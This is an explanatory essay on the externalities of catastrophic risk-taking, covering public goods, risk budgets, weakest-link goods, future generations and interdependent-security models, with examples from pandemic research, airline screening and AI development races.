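# Externalities of Risk-Taking Under Catastrophic Risk

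## What it means to put a shared risk on others

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that it would reach far beyond the people who caused it, as a pandemic or a nuclear war would. Some of that risk comes from nature, and some comes from laboratories, governments and companies that take risks for their own reasons. Researchers in economics, philosophy and AI governance have asked how much of the danger the risk-taker bears and how much everyone else does, and whether people share safety from such disasters or compete for it.

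Experiments on H5N1, a strain of bird flu, are one example of putting a shared risk on others. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, describe a dispute between scientists who consider the experiments necessary for understanding pandemics and critics who fear that an accident or misuse could start one. The laboratory gets the findings and the credit, but an escaped virus would infect people with no connection to the research.

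In a nuclear confrontation, a government may put its missiles on higher alert to show resolve. If that makes a mistaken launch more likely, it also increases the danger to the adversary's population and to downwind countries that are not involved in the conflict.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The companies earn the revenue from these models, but the victims of such a weapon would include many people who had never used the models.

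### Externalities and types of good

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count when deciding. The traditional example, also used in *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), is pollution. A factory owner weighs the factory's own costs against its profit and leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the tourists who stay away. The total cost to everyone, called the social cost, is then higher than the private cost, and the factory produces too much. When a firm pays for research, others benefit by using the resulting knowledge for free, so firms pay for too little research.

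Economists have two standard remedies for externalities, and both are harder to apply to catastrophic risk. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could instead bargain with each other, but as Helbling notes, this needs clear property rights, low negotiating costs and parties who are equally well informed. People who are not yet born cannot negotiate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes a similar point about AI companies, which future generations cannot penalize, and adds that a large enough harm could exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

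That last point also limits a proposal from Farquhar and colleagues to put a price on a research project's estimated risk and add it to the project's budget. The estimate could come from an official assessment or, if the law made liability insurance compulsory, from insurers. But an insurer who can go bankrupt has little reason to charge for losses beyond the point of bankruptcy, which matter most here. An official assessment avoids this problem but still requires a credible estimate. For frontier AI, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies keep the private gains but don't account for the harms of catastrophic risk when they make decisions about scaling and release. One of those harms occurs even without a disaster, because people are afraid and society spends effort responding to their fear.

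Safety is a good, and how people gain or lose it depends partly on what type of good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a good as rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with rice, and excludable if people can be kept from benefiting, as with land. A symphony is non-rival. The light from a street lamp is non-excludable, since whoever pays for the lamp cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. Combining the two properties gives four types of good.

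| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good (food, clothes) | Club good (a film in a cinema) |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource (fish stocks) | Public good (national defence) |

People tend to underpay for public goods. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a public good costs 150 and two people each value it at 100. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than if they had cooperated.

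Protection from infectious disease is partly a public good in this sense, because people who stay healthy don't infect others. But whether something is public can change. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, treats epidemic polio as a "public bad" that became excludable once a vaccine could protect particular people. Commenters on *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, an online discussion, disagree about whether safety from extinction is rival.

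### Ten actors and one disaster

A short calculation shows why a risk-taker who would die in the disaster along with everyone else can still impose an externality. Let there be *n* actors, and let *pᵢ* be the chance that actor *i* sets off a disaster that ruins them all. If the risks are independent, meaning that one actor's luck has no bearing on another's, the group survives only if every actor gets through without an accident:

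P(no disaster) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses the same product for the fraction of civilizations that survive several independent threats.

If ten actors each take an independent 1% risk of ruining the group, the chance of survival is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.44%, so the total risk is 9.56%. The total is less than 10% because more than one accident can happen, but the group can only be ruined once. If one actor abstains, the total falls to 8.65%, so each actor adds about 0.91 percentage points when the other nine go ahead. An actor who took the risk alone would add a full percentage point. Abstaining therefore reduces the total risk slightly less when others take the risk too.

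Suppose that each of the ten would lose 100 units in the disaster, or 1,000 in all. One actor's decision to go ahead adds 9.14 units to the group's expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). That actor bears only a tenth of the increase, or 0.91 units. If the actor privately gains 3 units by going ahead, it comes out about 2 units ahead on average, and the other nine together lose about 8.2.

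Each of the ten actors adds at most 1 unit to its own expected loss by going ahead, no matter how many others do, so a gain of 3 is always worth taking. When all ten go ahead, each gains 3 but has an expected loss of 9.56. All of them would have been better off if nobody had gone ahead, just as the two people in the earlier example would have been better off splitting the bill.

An actor exposed to a shared disaster has reason to be careful, but only in proportion to its own share of the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all human cognitive work. Each rival loses D in a catastrophe. Even a rival that counts its own loss in full deploys too early from society's point of view, because their combined loss is 2D.

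*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a more general form of the gap, for a company at risk of a security breach. If the breach has probability *p* and costs the company *L*, the expected damage to society is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *e* is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of the company's own loss. In Tan's race *e* would be 1, and among the ten actors it is 9. If the disaster also struck a thousand bystanders who each had as much to lose as an actor, *e* would be 1,009.

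In the model, a company can deploy less than it would in a world without breaches and still deploy more than is best for society. Visible caution, such as the extra safeguards on the AI models of 2025, is therefore weak evidence that a company has considered everyone's losses, since it may have considered only its own.

Courts and economists also do this sum differently when they apply the Hand Rule, a test for negligence that weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk it removes. According to Cooter and Porat's *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?*, courts usually count only the reduction in risk to the victims, whereas economists also count the reduction in risk to the injurer. In the ten-actor case, a court would put the benefit of one actor's restraint at about 8.2 units and an economist at about 9.1. The difference is about a tenth of the economist's total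 with ten equal stakes, but it would be half with two.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but real risks are often connected. If all ten actors relied on the same faulty safety test and would fail together or not at all, the total risk would be 1%, and one actor's restraint would not reduce it while the others went ahead. Developers who say that a rival would build the same system anyway have this situation in mind. Their argument fails when the risks are independent, because each additional actor adds another 0.91 percentage points.

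Individual risks that look tolerable for one year can be intolerable when they are repeated every year. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a formula for the median time until one of several independent actors ends civilization, assuming each has the same chance of doing so in any given year. For ten actors at 1% a year, the median is 6.9 years, and for nine it is 7.7.

### Added, shifted and contained risk

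The ten actors create *added risk*, meaning risk-taking that raises the total expected loss, including the expected loss to people who did not choose the risk. Not every risky act creates added risk.

*Shifted risk* is a change in who bears a loss while the total stays about the same. For example, a homeowner who fits a visible lock may only send the burglar next door. Shavell (1991) models such precautions in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* and points out that people who act alone may be glad to divert theft to others, but give no weight to general deterrence, the drop in theft that follows when burglary pays less everywhere. Private precaution can therefore miss the level best for homeowners as a group. The nearest term in the economics of pollution is the "transferable" externality. Bird (1987), in *The Transferability and Depletability of Externalities*, separates it from the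 non-transferable kind because he thinks the difference matters for how governments should price pollution.

*Contained risk* is risk that can harm only the actor who takes it, such as a climber who goes up alone and won't need anyone to attempt a rescue. Whether AI development is a contained risk depends on whom a failure would harm. *Both eyes open* (2023), a model of AI companies and their regulators, first assumes that an AI disaster harms only the company that stood to profit from the breakthrough. It then makes the risk collective. This widens the range of conditions under which society would want unsafe companies to become safe, because each company is now exposed to disasters that others cause.

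One way to classify an act is to compare the world with it to the world without it, starting with the total expected loss across everyone. If that total rises and at least some of the increase falls on people other than the actor, the act adds risk. If the total stays about the same but different people now stand to lose, the act shifts risk. Many acts do some of both. A government that buys up a scarce vaccine shifts infections from its own citizens to foreigners, and it may also change the total number of infections, depending on where the doses would have prevented the most transmission. Deciding whether the total stays about the same therefore requires measurement.

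Putting a risk on others also raises the question of whether they agreed to it or received compensation. When a volunteer accepts a fair payment to be infected in a vaccine trial, the payment makes the researchers take the volunteer's risk into account. A tax on dangerous research would also make researchers consider the risk to others, but the money would go to the treasury, and the people at risk would still not have been asked. A tax can therefore correct the decision without settling what the risk-taker owes those people. Compensation for an extinction-level disaster would have to be paid in advance because nobody would survive to receive it.

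### Direct danger and competitive pressure

So far we have assumed that each actor's risk is fixed, but in practice one actor's risk-taking may lead others to take more. This effect on rivals' incentives is called competitive pressure, and it is separate from the danger that the actor creates directly.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, remarks that a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses competitive position, while the benefit goes to society at large. The shared benefit is an ordinary externality and would exist even if the developer had no competitors. The developer loses position only because its rivals don't slow down too.

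*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes how pressure to take risks can build up among competitors. An actor that would be cautious with a secure lead accepts more risk to gain or keep a lead. Its competitors do the same, which gives the first actor reason to accept even more, until each must either tolerate more risk or leave the race.

The same distinction applies, less dramatically, to *cognitive debt*, the gradual loss of skill among people who let AI do their thinking. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models one externality from systemic risk, in which each person ignores their own small contribution to the fragility of the whole system. It models a separate "arms-race" externality, in which people who use less AI than their peers fall behind a common benchmark. Nobody gains by cutting back alone, even though everyone would prefer a world with less use.

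An actor can add more risk by putting pressure on its rivals than by its own risk-taking. Suppose that nine actors each run a 1% risk of catastrophe, for a total of 8.65%, and a tenth joins them at 1%. The newcomer directly adds 0.91 percentage points. But if its arrival leads the other nine to cut corners and double their risk to 2%, the total rises to 17.5%, and almost nine-tenths of the increase comes from their response. The doubling is hypothetical, and how strongly real rivals respond is an empirical question.

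The two effects can also occur separately. A laboratory with no competitors can endanger others directly without pressuring any rival to take risks. A company whose reckless experiment could hurt only itself poses no direct danger to others, but if the experiment puts it ahead, its rivals may feel compelled to try something similar with a technology whose failures would harm people outside the company.

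## Which parts of catastrophe prevention are shared and which are divisible

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called the reduction of existential risk a global public good. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Markets may supply too little protection against such risks, as they do with other public goods.

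Bostrom wanted an international framework that would share the cost fairly, or at least fund roughly the right amount of prevention. But he thought sharing the cost was only part of the problem. If most countries banned a dangerous technology and a few less scrupulous ones built it anyway, the ban might do little to improve safety. Holdouts could also demand so much for signing a treaty that the other countries could not bribe them all, even if every country would be better off if all of them signed.

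Even if survival is a public good, the things that produce it may not be. It is also unclear whether an actor who takes risks uses up something that others need.

### A dispute about the commons

David Krueger, an AI researcher, posted *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* on the forum LessWrong on 7 February 2019. He argued in a few sentences that everyone benefits from a lower chance that everyone will die, but that people have too little incentive to protect the safety of all because they value their own safety above a stranger's. The title compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource open to everyone, such as a shared pasture.

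One commenter objected that a pasture is rival, and that the usual remedy is an owner who decides who may graze and at what price. The commenter thought prevention was more like a lighthouse, which *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside 2009), a review of a book on global public goods, gives as the classic example of a public good. A lighthouse owner would have nothing to ration, since one ship's use of the light leaves no less for the next. The hard part is deciding how much to spend, because nobody has to reveal what the light is worth to them.

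The lighthouse comparison works well for a disaster that would kill everyone. A government that prevents an extinction-level pandemic can't exclude anyone from the benefit, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. The comparison works less well for smaller disasters, in which a country may be able to protect its own citizens and nobody else.

Economists have a partial answer to how much to spend, which Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, describes in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). If people will pay a certain amount to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they implicitly value a life at about a thousand times that amount. The economist Charles Jones applied this method to extinction risk from AI. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing,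 and in his main version with purely selfish people, the figure is above 8%. These figures can stand in for the missing price, but they rely on what people pay to avoid small personal dangers, and they don't oblige anyone to spend the money.

Another participant in the *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* thread suggested that x-risks might be easier to prevent than overgrazing. Someone who does far more than their share still comes out well ahead if the effort succeeds, because they survive. Someone else pointed out in reply that the calculation has to include the probability of success. Suppose that a $10,000 gift lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, and that the giver values their own life at $10 million. The gift is then worth a tenth of a cent to the giver. If all 8 billion people value their lives equally highly, it is worth $8 million to humanity.

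### When risk-taking is rival

Another reply to the lighthouse argument was that "risky behavior is the resource". If one party takes more risk, others must take less to keep the total within what society will accept. This makes risk-taking rival, but only under certain conditions.

Suppose a group sets a risk budget of at most a 1% chance of catastrophe per decade. If one actor's projects use 0.7 percentage points of that budget, 0.3 points remain for everyone else. (Independent risks of 0.7% and 0.3% combine to 0.998%, so adding them is accurate enough.) A second actor whose project carries a risk of 0.5 points must make it safer, shrink it or drop it.

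Without a ceiling, the second actor goes ahead and total risk rises to about 1.2%. The first actor has harmed the second by putting it in more danger, but there is no rivalry because the second is still as free to act as before.

Rivalry also requires a ceiling that binds, meaning that the actors together want more risk than it allows. If the first actor uses 0.2 percentage points and the second wants 0.5, both fit under a 1% ceiling, so neither limits the other.

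When a binding ceiling keeps total risk from rising above 1%, an actor who takes more risk reduces the others' opportunities but not their safety. An authority can then apply the commons remedy by dividing the risk budget into permits that actors can trade. The permits would end up with whoever gained the most from each unit of risk.

Such a market would need much better measurements than anyone has. The Australian Treasury lecture contrasts extinction risk with house fires, which strike about 1 house in 300 each year. Insurers can set prices from that number because long records make it reliable. Estimates of extinction risk rely on thin evidence, models and expert judgement. If the first actor's true risk were 1.4 points when everyone believed it was 0.7, that actor alone would exceed the ceiling without anyone knowing.

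The group must also agree on a ceiling before anyone can enforce it. A commenter on Krueger's post doubted that people who disagree about which dangers are real could agree to penalize those who make them worse. Where no ceiling is enforced, safety is more like the lighthouse, and risk-taking is simply harmful.

### Existence, money and places in a shelter

A commenter in the *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* thread proposed that the resource is existence itself, which people can enjoy without using it up. But a dollar of prevention funding spent on one project is not available for another, and the donor can choose who receives it.

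Distinguishing the result from the means of producing it resolves much of the disagreement. Survival is nonrival, meaning that one person's benefit from it doesn't reduce anyone else's. People who all want to prevent the same disaster can still compete fiercely for staff and money, because the resources used for prevention are limited. A researcher who spends a week on vaccines can't spend the same week testing an AI model, and a developer must divide its computing power between safety and capability research.

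Shelters may not protect most of the people who fund them. If a government taxed a population of 10 million to build shelters for 10,000 people, who would rebuild after a catastrophe, the shelters would not save 999 out of every 1,000 taxpayers. The commenter who raised this case pointed out that AI could present a similar problem, since a publicly funded programme might succeed in giving an advanced AI system values that some taxpayers reject.

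A public good need not benefit everyone. The light from a street lamp is still non-rival and non-excludable when it keeps a neighbour awake. The shelter example therefore refutes Krueger's claim that everybody benefits from prevention, but it doesn't show that humanity's survival is rival. A place in the shelter is rival, and so is control over the future that follows, because two groups that both survive can't both have the final say over what an AI system values.

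Bostrom's definition of existential disaster covers part of this problem because it includes futures in which humanity's successors survive but achieve only an extremely narrow part of what would be possible and desirable. If an AI system built to prevent extinction produced such a future, the result would still be an existential disaster.

The burdens of prevention can be unequal too. Bostrom argues that states should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that insists on developing a technology that could destroy humanity. Everyone would share the benefit of such an attack, but that country's people would suffer most of the damage. Bostrom adds that it may be right to compensate them, many of whom would bear little or no blame.

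### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety failures drive away a company's customers or lead to fines, which gives it a selfish reason to prevent them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

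The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Next, the firms decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers. The provider's training helps all the firms, but a firm's own training helps only that firm. If the provider uses *n* pieces of safety data and a firm adds *k*, the firm's effective amount of training is

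k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful for the firm's particular task. Each firm has a target level and makes up any shortfall. Suppose that the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider uses 2,500 pieces of data, they are worth 50 to the firm, which adds 50 of its own. If the provider uses 10,000, the firm adds nothing.

Competition raises the firms' targets. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when sales only move between firms. With five firms and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. Firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Whether they invest more than would be best for firms and consumers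 together depends on the intensity of competition. In the five-firm example they invest too little by this standard, but they would invest too much if their products were closer substitutes.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because bargaining gives it only part of the value the training creates. All the firms could gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee and they have no way to pay jointly. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

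Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and his measure of market welfare does not directly count the harm accidents do to consumers. His results therefore don't show that competition makes companies careful about pandemics. In his analysis, competition rewards safety because the firm itself bears the consequences of its failures. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the company's customers, so they could not punish it by leaving.

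The following table applies the tests of rivalry and excludability to these parts of prevention and several others.

| Part of prevention | Rival? | Excludable? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of humanity | No | No | Public good |
| Published safety findings | No | No | Public good, but a club good while the findings are secret |
| Disease surveillance | No, since many countries can use the same warning | Only if governments withhold data | Public good when governments share the data |
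| Vaccine doses | Yes | Yes | Private good, although a vaccinated person may also protect others |
| Shelters | Yes, once full | Yes | Club good until full, then a private good |
| Researchers' time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Safety that customers pay for | No for the provider's training, which serves every firm | Yes, through the access fee | Club good, but a firm's own training is a private good |
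| Permission to take risks under a binding ceiling | Yes | Only if an authority controls access | Common-pool resource, or a private good with permits |

Several of these classifications depend on policy, since a laboratory can publish a finding or keep it secret, and a government can report an outbreak or hide it. Free-riding mainly threatens goods that nobody can be kept from using. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, each government has reason to hope that others will pay for safer laboratories and better disease surveillance.

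### How contributions combine

The level of a public good also depends on how different parties' contributions combine. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions add up, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good, and the largest sets the level of a best-shot good. Suppose that three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units:

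| Rule | Level for everyone | Level if the smallest contributor adds 1 | Level if the largest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Cutting greenhouse gases to avoid extreme climate change follows the sum rule, because a tonne cut anywhere has the same effect on the climate. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, since any country where the virus still circulated could have reinfected the others. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good because one successful mission is enough.

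Hirshleifer found that, compared with the sum rule, underprovision tends to be milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Nobody can make up for the smallest contributor to a weakest-link good, so that contributor can't leave the work to others. With a best-shot good, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing without reducing how much of the good is provided.

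He also thought this explained why disasters tend to bring out unselfish behaviour. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, anyone who shirks endangers themselves too. But people can see what is at stake much more easily during a disaster than when they are trying to prevent one.

Hirshleifer (1985), in a short correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked through the weakest-link case for two parties. Suppose country A would contribute at most 4 units, however much country B gave, and B would contribute up to 7. They match each other up to 4, where A stops, and B stops too because anything more would be wasted. The best level for the two together is somewhere between 4 and 7, so B may gain by paying A to do more.

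Hirshleifer assumes that the outcome will be the highest level that both countries will match. But if both contributed only 2, neither would gain by raising its contribution alone. A weakest-link good can therefore fail badly if each party expects little from the others.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory's prediction that free-riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. People in the experiments contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory. But taking turns removes some of the guesswork that could keep a group stuck at a low level of contributions, so countries that must act without knowing what others will do may find weakest-link goods harder to provide.

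The prediction for best-shot goods seems to conflict with *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article in the magazine *Resources*. The article confidently predicts that someone would pay to deflect a massive asteroid if one were due to hit the Earth in 25 years, because a single country would have enough reason to do so alone.

The expectation that one country will step in is best justified when the danger is certain. A country that an asteroid would certainly destroy gains more from stopping it than the mission costs, even if it counts only its own citizens. It has less reason to act on an uncertain threat. Suppose that a search for undiscovered asteroids would cost $1 billion and be worth $10 billion to the world. A country that received 4% of the benefit would gain $0.4 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the search alone.

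Many dangers fall between the sum and weakest-link rules. Hirshleifer describes these cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here *X* is the level that everyone enjoys, *x₁* is the smallest contribution and *w₁* is its weight. The formula is the sum rule if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if *w₁* is 1 and the rest are 0.

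Laboratory safety looks like an intermediate case. Suppose three laboratories have a 5%, 1% and 0.1% chance of releasing a pandemic virus, for a combined risk of 6.04%. Halving the risk at the worst laboratory lowers the total to 3.57%, whereas halving it at the safest lowers it only to 6.00%. If halving a risk takes similar effort everywhere, the worst laboratory should get most of the attention. But removing a given amount of risk lowers the total by almost the same amount at any laboratory, so laboratory safety looks like a weakest-link good only if we measure contributions by effort rather than by the risk removed.

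### Protection that sends danger elsewhere

Some protection only shifts danger to someone else, as a homeowner's visible lock may do. In 1991 Jason Shogren and Thomas Crocker contrasted such transferable harm with harm that people can filter out. People who protect themselves separately tend to spend too much on passing harm to one another.

Suppose a thief steals one of ten cars each year and each car is worth $10,000, so every owner has an expected loss of $1,000. If one owner spends $200 on a visible steering lock and the thief steals one of the others instead, that owner is $800 better off, but the expected loss of the other nine rises to $1,111 each. If all ten buy locks and the thief still steals one car a year, each owner has spent $200 without reducing their expected loss.

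A hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car also protects cars without one, because thieves can't tell which cars have it. Suppose that one $200 transmitter prevents a tenth of thefts among ten owners, saving each of them $100. Leaving aside the better chance of getting their own car back, the buyer has too little reason to pay $200, even though the group would come out $800 ahead.

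In 1998, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a real device of this kind. They found that its availability was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in American cities, and estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. People therefore have reason to buy too little protection that deters theft and too much that diverts it to others.

The Australian Treasury lecture mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might use to build a virus. Screening is close to a weakest-link good, because an attacker turned away by one supplier can go to another that doesn't screen. One supplier's screening therefore makes the public hardly any safer unless its competitors screen too.

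The lecture also discusses better technology for tracing an attack to its source. Like the hidden transmitter, it can protect every potential victim at once, because an attacker who expects to be identified has reason to hold back whoever the target is. This should work better against governments than against terrorist groups. Leigh cites work arguing that incentives matter as much as capability for states, while limiting capability is central for non-state groups.

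Nobody can divert an extinction-level disaster to someone else, because it would strike everyone. Smaller disasters can sometimes be shifted. A weak push might move an asteroid's impact from one country to another, and in an epidemic one person's infection may only replace someone else's. People can also shift danger to the next generation by putting off costly safety work.

### People who are not yet born

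Future people cannot vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone to protect them. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh calls them unrepresented stakeholders and argues that most of the people with the biggest stake in avoiding extinction have not been born.

About 100 billion people have lived so far, according to the lecture, and the number still to come could reach into the trillions. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and only 1 trillion more would follow if humanity survived. The living would account for 0.8% of the lives at stake. A world government could stop countries from free-riding on one another, but if it cared only about its living citizens, it would still ignore the other 99.2% of those lives.

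This calculation assumes that people who never come to exist can lose something. Leigh presents two views from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, what matters is the total amount of wellbeing, so extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who is alive. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone, but it does not harm those who would have been born later.

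Bostrom notes that the size of the loss also depends on how heavily we discount the future. Economists often use rates of 3% to 5% a year. At 5%, one life today counts as much as about 39 billion lives in 500 years, and at 1%, as much as 145. Leigh thinks rates chosen for comparing streams of income are poorly suited to human lives, since few people would accept that Christopher Columbus was worth more than everyone alive today.

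Extinction risk still creates a large externality if future people are given no weight, because Jones's selfish calculations include only the living. The choice between the person-affecting and total views also matters less for smaller disasters, since people will be born afterwards and live with the damage. It matters a great deal for the shelters. A shelter for 10,000 people is worth the lives of those inside on a strict person-affecting view, but on the total view it could preserve almost everything at stake, because their descendants might number in the trillions.

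## Models of protection when a disaster can happen only once

In Hirshleifer's weakest-link model, no country contributes more than the least generous one, because anything more would be wasted. Actors who each risk a disaster can behave similarly. If a neighbour's accident could ruin an actor anyway, its own precautions add less to its safety, and it may give them up.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models how an airline's safety depends on other airlines' baggage screening. In December 1988, a bomb in a checked bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Someone had checked the bag in at Malta, and it reached the Pan Am plane through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it. Pan Am could have screened every bag that its own passengers checked in and still lost the aircraft.

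### Two neighbours

The model has two identical airlines, each deciding whether to pay *c* for a screening system. An airline that doesn't screen has a chance *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a chance *q* of loading one that explodes after transfer to the other airline. An airline loses *L* if a bomb explodes on its plane. Screening catches every bomb in bags checked in with the airline, but none in bags transferred from the other airline.

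The table shows one airline's expected cost in each case, first as a formula and then as a number for p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. These probabilities are far too high for real airlines, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Neighbour screens | Neighbour doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline screens** | c = 185 | c + qL = 285 |
| **Airline doesn't screen** | pL = 200 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

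The last formula includes (1 − p) because a bomb from the neighbour matters only if the airline hasn't already lost the plane to a bomb of its own.

If the neighbour screens, screening pays whenever *c* is below pL, which is 200 here. If the neighbour doesn't, the airline compares c + qL with pL + (1 − p)qL. Subtracting qL from both leaves

c < pL − pqL = pL(1 − q)

or 180 in the example. At a price of 185, screening is therefore worth buying next to a careful neighbour but not next to a careless one. "Both screen" and "neither screens" are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither airline gains by changing its choice alone. Yet each airline's expected cost is 185 in the first case and 280 in the second.

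If screening costs less than 180, each airline screens regardless of what the other does. If it costs between 200 and 280, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma and neither screens. The outcome depends on what each airline expects of the other only if the cost is between 180 and 200. In that range, a credible promise by one airline to screen could be enough to make both safe.

### Why it matters that the loss happens once

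The gap between 200 and 180 comes entirely from the assumption that a plane can explode only once. An airline that doesn't screen has a 2% chance (0.2 × 0.1) of being struck by both bombs. Screening saves nothing in that case, since the neighbour's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway, so the expected saving falls by 2% of 1,000, or 20.

If the losses added up, as they would with two thefts, the airline would compare c + qL with pL + qL. The neighbour's carelessness would still cost it 100, but this would not affect its decision because qL is on both sides, so the threshold would stay at 200.

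*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives death, extinction and bankruptcy as examples of events that can happen only once. It also includes events so dreadful that nobody can reasonably consider more than one, such as a nuclear meltdown in a crowded region. When a disaster can happen only once, the actors' risks overlap, because a disaster that one actor avoids causing might still be caused by another. This is why, in the earlier calculation with ten actors, one actor's abstaining reduced the total risk by slightly less than that actor's own 1%.

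### Many neighbours

With more neighbours, much depends on how many of them a single failure can hurt. A bomb destroys one plane, but a virus that enters a network through one unprotected computer can damage all the others. If each unprotected computer has an independent chance *q* of infecting the rest, a computer with n − 1 unprotected neighbours escapes them all with probability (1 − q)^(n − 1). Protection then pays only if

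c < pL(1 − q)^(n − 1)

With the same numbers as before and nine unprotected neighbours, the threshold is about 77. If nobody in this network of ten computers buys protection, each owner has an expected loss of 690, although protection at 185 each would have removed the danger. As the network grows, the threshold falls towards zero. Among ten airlines the threshold is 180.9, close to the figure for two, because a transferred bag can reach only one of the other nine. A laboratory that could start a pandemic is more like the computer than the airline, because one accident could harm all the others.

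The effect is much weaker when disasters are rare. If nine neighbours each have a 1% chance of ruining everyone, the threshold falls by less than 9%. An actor's own care starts to look pointless only when it thinks others are fairly likely to cause the disaster. It may think so over several decades, or if it is very pessimistic about its rivals, but not for a single year in which everyone's risk is small.

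### Tipping and cascading

Heal and Kunreuther also model actors with different risks. In one example, two computers each have a 10% chance of catching a virus and passing it on, a third has a 50% chance of passing one on, and a loss again costs 1,000. Protection costs the first two owners 85 each. While nobody else has protection, it is worth 45 to either of them (0.1 × 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the third owner buys it, the factor of 0.5 drops out, protection becomes worth 90 to each of the other two, and both buy it.

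This is tipping, in which a change by one actor, or a few, leads all the rest to change. Neither of the first two owners could have caused it, because if one had bought protection alone, the value of protection to the other would have risen only to 50.

In a cascade, owners buy protection one after another. Suppose protection would cost one of the first two owners 85 and the other 95. After the third owner bought it, only the owner who could get it for 85 would buy it at first. That second purchase would remove the last outside danger to the remaining owner, for whom protection would then be worth 100, so that owner would buy it too.

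Tipping could make safety policy cheaper. When any given actor is equally likely to harm each of the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the actors who endanger others most. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, found that this group is also the cheapest to persuade.

The help may only need to be temporary. Suppose that the third owner has a 50% chance of catching a virus and that protection costs 450. Protection is worth 405 to that owner while the others are unprotected and 500 once they have followed. A temporary payment of a little over 45 could therefore leave all three protected permanently. But tipping won't work on an actor whose protection costs more than pL, because that actor wouldn't buy it even if others posed no risk.

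### How recklessness harms others twice

Tipping can also make things worse. Suppose both airlines are screening, at an expected cost of 185 each, and one stops, perhaps because its managers underestimate the danger. This directly raises the other airline's expected cost by 100, to 285.

The first airline's recklessness adds danger and also makes screening less worthwhile for the second, so the second stops screening too. Stopping saves the second airline 5 and costs the first 80.

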